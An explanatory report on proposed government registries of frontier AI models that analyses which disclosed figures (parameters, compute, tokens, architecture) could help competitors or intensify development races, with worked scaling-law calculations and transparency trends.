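# Commercial and race risks of disclosing AI model architecture, size, compute and training data in a registry

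## What an AI model registry would record, and why developers object

An AI model registry is a government database in which developers must enter specified facts about their most capable models: who built a model, how large it is, how much computation and data went into it, what design it follows and how it performed in tests. Other industries have long had registries. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration keeps them for drugs, medical devices and food plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps one for products that contain nuclear material. The EU requires chemical firms to register any substance they produce or import there in amounts above one tonne a year.

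Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a registry to governments in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They argued that officials knew only what the companies had chosen to tell them, and that the companies themselves could "only guess about what their peers have". Under their proposal, the law would require any developer whose model passed a threshold slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developer would keep the model and its data files. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, which would give customers a reason to check that a model was registered.

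Fourteen months later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a full design. Hadfield co-wrote the paper, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The proposed registry has four purposes. Governments would use it to monitor the capabilities and risks of leading models, to identify which models a given law applies to and whom to contact when something goes wrong, and to gather facts for later rules. Running it would also build technical skill inside the civil service. A developer would report what it already knows about a model and could then release the model whatever the entry contained, so registration would not be a form of licensing.

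That restraint suits the politics of 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies review of frontier AI law up to June 2026, found that the most demanding US state bills had stalled while modest ones close to existing company practice became law. A US executive order of June 2, 2026, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, disclaims any power to create mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for new models, but the quoted passage does not mention registration.

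### The quantities in an entry

Six terms recur in every argument about what developers should disclose.

A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the values inside it that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

Developers count training data in *tokens*, which for a language model are usually words or pieces of words. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on an estimated 16 trillion tokens, the largest figure McKernon and colleagues could find in 2024.

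*Active parameters* are the parameters a model uses to process each token. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so its total size can be misleading. The largest model by total parameter count that McKernon and colleagues found had 1.6 trillion parameters, and they estimated that only a small minority would be active at any one time.

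*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures an amount of work, not a speed. The cited estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is on the order of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A model's *architecture* is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. GPT-3 is a single stack of 96 transformer layers. Many other models share this general design but differ greatly in detail.

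*Training method* is how the model is produced: data preparation, the learning algorithm, the order of the training stages, and the settings. Further training on human feedback turned GPT-3, which merely continued text, into the conversational ChatGPT. Better methods and designs also save money. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months.

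Size, compute and data interest governments because of *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from the three together. Nobody yet has a test that reliably measures how dangerous a model is, so McKernon and colleagues use these numbers as proxies for capability. Architecture provides context for the numbers, since a small model with an efficient design can outperform a larger one.

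### What developers would have to file

The 2024 design sets an accuracy requirement for three of the numbers and leaves the rest to description.

| Item | What the developer would file | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | A count | Within 10% of the true value |
| Active parameters | The average in use, over a wide range of inputs | No separate figure |
| Training compute | FLOP, including retraining and fine-tuning | Within 10% of an independent assessment |
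| Amount of data | A count of tokens | Within 5% of the correct value |
| Types of data | Categories from a list, such as text, images, audio, video or genetic data | Not applicable |
| Architecture | General type, notable innovations, number and kinds of layers, any external memory, kinds of input and output | Enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones |

Developers would have to register models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>14</sup> tokens, or running on at least 10<sup>12</sup> active parameters. For models in dangerous fields such as biological weapons and cyberattack, the compute threshold would be 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. McKernon and colleagues chose these values to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and cover the next generation. They expected to revise the values, and would soon have had to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*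 (2026) reports that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, a rate at which it grows tenfold in about twenty months. Developers would register models before public release, check their entries twice a year, and file a complete new entry when a new version exceeded the family's previous best by a set margin, with 20% suggested.

The tolerances allow for measurement error, but they do little to hide the figures from a reader who should not have them. OpenAI could have filed anything from 157.5 to 192.5 billion parameters for the largest GPT-3 model, and any number in that range would have shown roughly how large it was. The tolerances are also hard to apply. "Within 10% of an independent assessment" requires an assessor, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that rules in both the EU and the US have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with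 no technical means of checking them. For the token count, the registry would also have to specify whether the 5% margin applies to the size of the data collection or to the number of tokens processed in training. These can differ because a developer may train on some of its data several times and leave other parts out.

Architecture is the difficult item to register. McKernon and colleagues want developers to name "any significant innovations or departures from standard architectures", but without enough detail for anyone to copy the model or learn trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The fact that a departure exists and works may itself be what a developer is protecting. McKernon and colleagues also concede that regulators will struggle to verify technical descriptions, and that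 developers therefore have a strong incentive to keep them vague.

Their summary lists the "provenance" of training data among the things to record, but the detailed recommendation covers only the amounts and types of data. It leaves the most contentious question, the data's sources and copyright status, for later. The required items do not include training method, which Hadfield and colleagues had included in 2023.

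*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the demands that governments might make of developers into four groups: notice before a frontier training run, information about security, reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. A government could have all of this without learning how many layers a model has or how many tokens it was trained on. Without those details, it would lose some ability to forecast and would have less information for checking developers' claims about what their models can do.

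### Two fears

Developers would probably resist a registry partly because filing takes time and because they may suspect that a database is a first step towards heavier rules. On secrecy, McKernon and colleagues expect objections mainly over architecture, training data and hardware. Details of an architecture could help competitors replicate or improve on it. Training data is proprietary and scarce enough to be an advantage in itself. Companies also keep their use of hardware private for competitive reasons, which is one of several reasons the proposal asks for little information about it. These are predictions. As evidence that the industry would push back, McKernon and colleagues cite its lobbying on AI regulation in general, which shows that developers dislike rules but not which facts they most want to hide, or why.

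Their central warning is that some information could be hazardous to share publicly. They list algorithm design, model size, the amounts of compute and training data, and the details of training algorithms as things that "could lead to race dynamics or represent commercial advantages". Fuelling a race and losing a commercial advantage are quite different harms and need separate treatment.

Developers fear that disclosure would help rivals at their expense. A rival could skip an experiment that the developer paid for, or set its prices knowing roughly what the developer's costs are. The rival's gain partly offsets the developer's loss, so disclosure doesn't necessarily harm the public, but it does if firms respond by investing less in research. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that discouraging trade secrecy makes it harder to profit from new ideas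 and so weakens the incentive to look for them. Bostrom also notes that copying takes time, which gives the originator a temporary monopoly, and that firms do research partly so they can absorb what others discover. He judges the net effect of openness required by regulation to be ambiguous.

The concern about race dynamics is that disclosure could lead each developer to speed up or cut safety work for fear that a rival will get there first. The harm would fall mainly on others, and the objecting company may itself be one of the racers. McKernon and colleagues cite only two works for this claim, Bostrom's paper and *Racing to the Precipice*, a formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Elsewhere, in a passing remark about leaks of hardware data, they cite a website that tracks AI companies. The two theoretical works share an author, and neither is about filing facts with a regulator.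 By "openness" Bostrom mostly means releasing source code to the world and publishing freely about algorithms, which would disclose much more than a registry entry.

### Two routes to a race

Unlike the 2024 warning, however, Bostrom's argument distinguishes between two effects of disclosure. Disclosure can tighten a race by giving rivals usable know-how, or it can change their behaviour by showing them where they stand in it.

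Know-how spreads between developers through the *diffusion channel*. If every developer has the same algorithms, Bostrom reasons, only differences in computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up close to the front. A leader with close rivals risks being overtaken if it pauses. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a three-month lead must either skip the work or give up first place, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip it. Developers face the same choice with any safeguard that makes a system slower or less capable.

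How much of this a registry could cause depends on how much know-how its entries contain. Source code would contain a lot, but "a transformer with 96 layers" contains very little, and a filed compute figure does not supply a rival with chips. The items most likely to matter are architecture, if developers describe their innovations candidly, and training method, if a government follows the 2023 list rather than the 2024 one.

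The *information channel* can affect a race without transferring any know-how. A company that learns that a competitor has just trained a model with ten times its own compute gets no help in building one, but it may bring a launch forward or cut short a round of testing. It may also conclude that it cannot catch up and stop trying. Bostrom finds the effect of openness about capabilities "mixed" because it helps society prepare but makes the race worse in some theoretical models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, danger generally rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

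McKernon and colleagues want size, compute and token counts because together they roughly predict what a model can do. A competitor could use them to make the same prediction as an official. The risk of informing rivals about the state of the race is therefore harder to remove than the risk of spreading the recipe for a model. A government can leave the recipe out of an entry and lose little, but if it made the figures too coarse for rivals to learn anything about the race, it would learn little about the race itself.

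Disclosure can also cause commercial harm without intensifying a race, or the reverse. A lagging developer that copies the leader's cheaper training technique costs the leader money, but it may remain years behind and have no effect on anyone's safety work. A compute figure alone might give rivals nothing of commercial value but still prompt them to speed up development.

### Who reads the entry

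The dispute depends on who can see the registry's entries. When Hadfield and colleagues wrote, the draft EU AI Act would have put details of models in a public database. They proposed instead that developers disclose details only to governments, which would have to keep them confidential. McKernon and colleagues likewise would let the public check only whether a model is registered. If an entry stays with the regulator, rivals learn nothing from it, so neither fear can come true unless someone leaks the entry, steals it or persuades a government to publish it.

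A public registry would also be read by people who don't compete with developers, such as copyright holders and journalists, and they would look first at the sources of training data. McKernon and colleagues note that developers already keep quiet about these sources because the details invite lawsuits and criticism. That harm to developers is real but separate from the two fears, and it may be part of the reason some object on trade-secret grounds.

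A foreign state that reads the registry can pass what it learns to its own developers (diffusion). It can also take a large compute figure as a sign that it is falling behind and respond with public spending that few companies could match. A rival developer has less power than a state but more skill, because its engineers have trained such models and can compare the filed figures with their own.

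## What a competitor could calculate from size, compute and data figures

Suppose a rival's engineers get hold of a registry entry. One approximation connects its three main numbers and lets them work out facts that the entry does not contain:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters active for each token, since the rest aren't used in that token's computation.

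*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, a transformer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic and so adds four more. The count leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small unless the model reads very long texts.

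The approximation is fairly accurate for a real model. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Gopher in 2021 with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the true figure at 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The approximation is therefore about an eighth too low, which is not much more than the 10% error that the 2024 registry design would allow in a filed compute figure.

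### The training bill

Training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the run would take 1.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $8.3 million.

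A competitor can get the compute figure from the registry entry, but must guess the chips' speed and hourly price to estimate the dollar cost. If each chip performs 3 to 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, training could cost between $5 million and $17 million. Much of that uncertainty is about engineering skill. Gundlach notes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that developers can shorten training without reducing the number of operations. A rival cannot tell from a FLOP count whether a developer has done this.

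This cost estimate also leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists a March 2026 piece titled "Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending" in its index of posts, *Our latest work*. A rival would therefore probably need more than $8.3 million to match the invented model. The training cost that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for one of its models should be read with the same caution.

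McKernon and colleagues also propose that developers report the total speed, in FLOP per second, of the clusters on which they train and run models. A rival could then estimate how long a training run takes. Ten thousand of the assumed chips would finish the hypothetical run in about 17 days, so the rival would know that the developer could train a model of this size about twenty times a year. This may be more useful than the cost of the last model for judging how soon the next one might arrive.

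### The cost of every answer

A developer pays for training once, but it pays to run the model every time someone uses it, and that cost depends on the model's active size. Producing a token requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter, or 10<sup>11</sup> operations for the invented model. At the assumed speed and price, a million tokens take 250 chip-seconds and cost about 14 cents.

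The real cost would be higher, because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. The number is still useful to a competitor as a minimum. If the developer charged $3 for those million tokens, a rival could see that the developer had plenty of room to cut its price. A rival whose own model had 100 billion active parameters would know that its model did twice the arithmetic for each token.

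A model's total parameter count affects how much memory it needs. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, however few of them are active at once, so a rival can use the total to calculate the minimum number of chips needed to hold one copy of the model.

### Withholding one figure

A government might keep the token count confidential because training data is the most contentious item in an entry, but this would hide very little if it published size and compute. Dividing 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by six times 50 billion parameters gives the 20 trillion tokens.

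Rounding doesn't help much either. If the published size and compute are each within 10% of the true figures, the rival's estimate will be between 16.4 and 24.4 trillion tokens, or from 18% below the true count to 22% above it. The extremes occur when one figure is too high and the other too low. Keeping the token count confidential would thus widen a reader's margin of error only from the permitted 5% to about 20%. A rival can calculate any of the three figures from the other two in the same way.

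Mixture-of-experts models are an exception if the government publishes only the total parameter count. Suppose the invented model has a trillion parameters in total. A rival using that number would infer one trillion training tokens, a twentieth of the real amount, and would overestimate the cost of serving the model. A government that wants to protect the training token count and serving cost of such models should therefore keep the active parameter count confidential.

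### What breaks the calculation

The formula describes one long pass through a body of text. Developers now do a good deal else.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute, which a count of the text used in initial training does not include. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a newsletter from the chip and AI analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came entirely from later training, centred on reinforcement learning. If this outside analysis is right, a rival that tracked only model size and the initial token count would have seen almost no change across several flagship models.

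The compute figure would have risen, but the single total required under the registry design is hard to interpret. Suppose the developer of the invented model spent a further 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on reinforcement learning and filed a total of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A rival that knew only the size and the total would infer 30 trillion tokens, 50% more than the model actually processed.

A rival that also had the token count could estimate the compute used for initial training, 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and subtract it from the total of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The remainder, a third of the total, went on later training, a strategic detail that outsiders would struggle to learn any other way. However, the permitted errors make this estimate very imprecise. If size and compute may each be off by 10% and tokens by 5%, the remainder could be anything from 1.2 to 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Asking for a single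 total therefore protects developers quite well, but it denies the regulator the same breakdown.

With *repeated data*, the number of tokens processed (D in the formula) exceeds the number in the collection. A developer that goes through a collection of 10 trillion tokens twice processes 20 trillion. The calculation recovers the 20 trillion but does not reveal the collection itself, which is the scarce asset. If the entry also gave the collection's size, a rival could divide the tokens processed by that size to estimate how many passes the developer made. With an error of 20%, the rival could tell two passes from one but not much more.

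Repeating training data also makes any forecast of performance less reliable, because a model learns less from a second pass over the same data than from the first. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a standard correction, which replaces the raw counts of tokens and parameters with smaller "effective" ones. A competitor that did not know the number of passes could not apply this correction.

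*Synthetic data*, text written by another model, causes a different error. In distillation, a closely related technique, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and needed 3% of the compute. People usually leave the teacher's training out of such compute figures. A rival that read such an entry might conclude that the developer had found a much better training method, when the small model had learned from a bigger one. A rival without a teacher of its own could use the amount of compute listed in the registry and get a much worse result.

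### A ratio that redirected an industry's spending

In the early 2020s, two published numbers did change how developers spent their money.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured their *loss*, the error a model makes when it predicts text. Loss fell smoothly as size, data and compute grew, which let them calculate how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data. They recommended putting most of any increase into size, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

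Developers largely made their models bigger without training them on more data. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher ranged from 175 to 280 billion parameters, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly less data than the others.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and reached a different answer. One of their three methods fitted this formula to the results:

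L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training data. The best use of a fixed amount of compute balances the two penalties, and all three methods showed that size and data should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had missed this partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the adjustments made during training, for every run. Results taken partway through a long run therefore made short runs look worse than they could have been. They had also relied mostly on much smaller models.

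To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, using 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. It was also cheaper to run than Gopher because it did a quarter of the arithmetic per token. Its ratio of twenty tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. Two years later, Llama 3.1-405B was trained on more than fifty times as many tokens as Gopher but had less than one and a half times as many parameters.

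In 2022, Chinchilla's size and token count were themselves know-how. Anyone who compared them and its test scores with Gopher's could have learned, without running 400 experiments, that a smaller model trained on more data performs better for the same compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that switching from Kaplan's ratio of size to data to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of a notable 2023 model. The estimate assumes that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and nobody knows how many did. Kaplan's ratio was also public, and it led developers to build oversized models for about two years, so a firm that copies a competitor's figures can copy its mistakes too.

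A leaked ratio would probably be worth less now, because no single ratio has replaced Chinchilla's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also have to pay for serving. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and serving takes two, so serving has used as much compute as training once a model has handled three times its training tokens. For the invented model, that happens at 60 trillion tokens. A developer that expects more traffic than that has good reason to choose a smaller model and train it for longer. Llama 3.1-405B had about 40 tokens per parameter, and the invented model has 400 per active parameter.

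The best model size also depends on the supply of data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) counts unique tokens separately from processed tokens and adds a penalty for overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises its data instead of learning general patterns. The penalty grows with model size and falls as the amount of unique data increases. If the amount of unique data is fixed, the best model size eventually shrinks as compute increases, the reverse of what both earlier rules recommend. Mixture-of-experts designs complicate the choice further because their need for data grows with total parameters, not active ones, according to work from 2025 cited in Tramel's *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026).

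A developer's ratio in 2026 thus depends on how much traffic it expects, how much good data it has and what design it uses. Competitors would like to know all of that, but they could not simply adopt the ratio, because their customers and data are different.

### What know-how is worth

An algorithmic improvement is worth the compute it saves. Researchers express this saving as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method matches the old method's result with half the compute, its gain is 2. Such a method would save $4.2 million on the invented run, and more than $400 million on a run a hundred times larger at the same prices.

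Three papers examine how fast such gains accumulate. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the standard reference, compared 231 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, so that old and new models could be compared even if they had never been tested on the same benchmark. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell.

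Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead, training small models with and without particular innovations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at the falling price of running open models and divided out the part due to cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3× (range 1.5× to 64×) | Initial training, 2012–2023 |
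| Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 2× to 50×) | Mostly initial training, judged by benchmark scores |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025, including later training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Innovations of 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Running models, not training them |
| Epoch AI, newsletter | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | One author's best guess for all training |

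*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that the three lowest estimates agree only by accident, because they describe different things. These estimates are the figure of 3 from the 2024 study, a similar one from *The Price of Progress* and a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The essay attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation.

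MIRI's figure is so much higher partly because it includes later training and covers more recent years. It also measures *catch-up* progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what another developer has already done. A follower can use the leader's model as a teacher or aim its training at known benchmarks. One reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave several reasons why the estimate was too high, but thought 3× per year was too low because the older method leaves out distillation and later training.

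The data are also sparse. The Epoch newsletter notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year. The statistical studies avoid such results by assuming a smooth trend shared by all developers, but this assumption is false because some developers have better methods than others. One critique cited in the newsletter suggests that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

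The faster the compute needed to match a given model falls, the less time a leader gains by keeping its methods secret, whether or not a registry exists. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the rival needs about two years to match the leader's current model. If it falls 16-fold, the rival needs ten months, and if it falls 60-fold, less than seven.

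### Do the gains carry over to smaller developers?

Those waiting times assume that a follower with little compute benefits from new methods as much as the leader does, but Gundlach and colleagues have evidence against this. Most of the innovations they tested saved less than half the compute. In very small models, all of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM, an older kind of network. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

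At larger scales, better algorithms made training an estimated 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the move to Chinchilla's ratio. Both save more as the compute budget grows, so developers with large budgets have gained far more from algorithmic progress than those with small ones. At a budget of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, better algorithms may have helped less over a decade than better chips did.

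The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the Epoch newsletter criticizes extrapolating the results across five orders of magnitude of compute. Even if the results hold, they give a leading developer little reassurance, because they suggest that a leaked method would be most useful to its closest competitors, which have large clusters of their own, and least useful to a start-up or a university.

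They also imply that a short architecture description could be valuable. If some methods work only at large scale, a developer cannot identify them with small experiments and has to spend heavily on large ones. Many ideas that look good in small models also fail in large ones. A rival that sees an unusual design feature named in a successful frontier model's entry therefore learns that the idea works at large scale. It may already know several versions of that idea from published papers and need only the assurance that one of them works.

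Layer counts are much less useful. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a standard transformer's parameter count is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 96 layers therefore give a width of about 12,300. A rival could use this formula to recover part of the "precise configurations" that the registry design tries to keep out. It would gain almost nothing, since Kaplan and colleagues also found that shape hardly affects performance. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

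More of a developer's know-how may lie in its data than in its architecture. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment, Patel and Han compared the progress in model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with the progress in public training data over roughly the same years. On what they call a naive reading, better extraction and selection of data accounts for most of the gains up to 2024. The Epoch newsletter also suggests that better data may explain much of what people credit to algorithms, and notes that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. The question is still open, because architecture contributed most in Gundlach's study of speedruns, which are contests to train a small model as fast as possible. A registry entry that lists only "text, images, audio" and a token count would reveal none of this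 know-how about data, but one that also explains how the developer filtered and mixed its data could reveal a lot.

### Ranking the items

The table orders the items by how much they would help a competitor build a better model. The last column rates how much a competitor could learn from each item about its own position in the race. The ratings are judgements based on the calculations and studies above.

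| Item | What a competitor could work out | Help in building a model | News about the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method and data preparation (absent from the 2024 design) | How to get more from the same compute | High | Low |
| Named architectural innovations | Which ideas work at full scale | Moderate to high | Low |
| Token count | Data reuse and the share of later training, if size and compute are also known | Low to moderate | Moderate |
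| Active parameters | Serving cost; token count, if compute is also known | Low | Moderate |
| Training compute | Scale of spending; relative efficiency, if test scores are public | Low | High |
| Total parameters | Memory needed to run the model | Low | Low |
| Number and kinds of layers | Approximate width of the network | Very low | Very low |

Training compute rates low on one measure and high on the other because rivals can compare it with public test results. If a developer matches its rivals' results with a fifth of the compute, they learn roughly how large its advantage is. They don't learn where the advantage comes from, and it may just be a good teacher model. But they know that the same results are possible with less compute, which may be reason enough to look for the method.

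The calculation can't show how competitors would respond to the figures. A rival that derives 20 trillion tokens from a published entry might buy more data, or it might have already assumed about that many. The developers that changed course after Chinchilla had a paper that explained the reasoning, reported hundreds of experiments and tested the prediction on a full-sized model. It is unclear whether the size and data figures alone would have persuaded them to spend millions of dollars differently.

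## What rivals have copied, and what they can learn without a registry

For several years, developers published the facts a registry would collect, and competitors were free to copy them. Most leading developers have since stopped, while others give away whole models. What rivals took from those disclosures, and how well they have kept up without them, is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether a registry would hurt developers commercially.

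### OpenAI stops publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 contained nearly all the information requested in the 2024 registry design. It listed the number of layers and width of all eight models, the compute used to train each, and the five text datasets they were trained on, with each dataset's token count and share of the training mix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses little about how the company built the model. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then trained further on human feedback. OpenAI withholds further details about the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data preparation and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

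Those reasons resemble the two fears about a registry, but OpenAI did not say which item raised which concern. It may have thought the layer count was sensitive, or it may have withheld it along with the other details. OpenAI did plan to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A confidential registry would also show the details to a few readers, but a government would choose those readers.

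Outsiders have tried to estimate the GPT-4 figures that OpenAI withheld. OpenAI had published a chart of the model's loss against training compute, but it scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute was 1, which hid the absolute figure. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined the chart with the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues and estimated about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. It then suggested that 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would be more realistic if GPT-4 used a mixture-of-experts design. The two parameter counts differ by a factor of about fifteen. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the first estimate implies 2.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than a hundred times Epoch AI's current estimate of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

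### Who still discloses what

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each developer's flagship model of May 2025. Seven developers reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents.

| Item | Developers that disclose it, out of 13 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
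| Size and other basic properties | 6 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Detailed architecture | 5 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta |
| Amount of training data | 5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Compute for the final training run | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Sources of licensed data | 1 | IBM |

The size count and the names in the first two rows follow from the developers' scores on four related indicators. All five developers that described their architecture in detail had made the scored model *open-weight*, so anyone can download its parameters and read the design from the files. None of the eight developers with a closed flagship model described its architecture in detail. Because the five developers' designs were already public, their disclosures don't show that companies are comfortable revealing their designs.

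IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, show that a company can publish its compute and survive. But their models were small. IBM put the full cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it. The researchers suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about data, and that companies treat compute as a competitive advantage. Some companies met none of the 34 indicators on data, compute and other inputs, while others met all of them. The researchers argue that this range points to company choice more than to any general pressure, but it is weak evidence, since a company with more to lose would choose secrecy.

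The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the questions got harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Two other signs of declining transparency don't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs published its training compute (6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the index's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

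Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds the same trend across more models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which probably understates real growth because the largest models are missing from the data. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, whereas in 2020 the split between releasing and withholding code was about even.

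In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and two days later it launched GPT-5 without disclosing even its parameter count. Epoch AI scores the open model at 141 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI was evidently willing to show competitors how it had built a model, as long as that model was well behind its best.

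### What other developers took from DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, with a technical report that explained the design. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its *multi-head latent attention* compresses what the model keeps in memory about earlier tokens, so long texts take less memory to handle. The model also has 256 small sub-networks in each layer, instead of the few large ones that many mixture-of-experts models had, and sends each token to eight of the 256, plus one more that every token shares.

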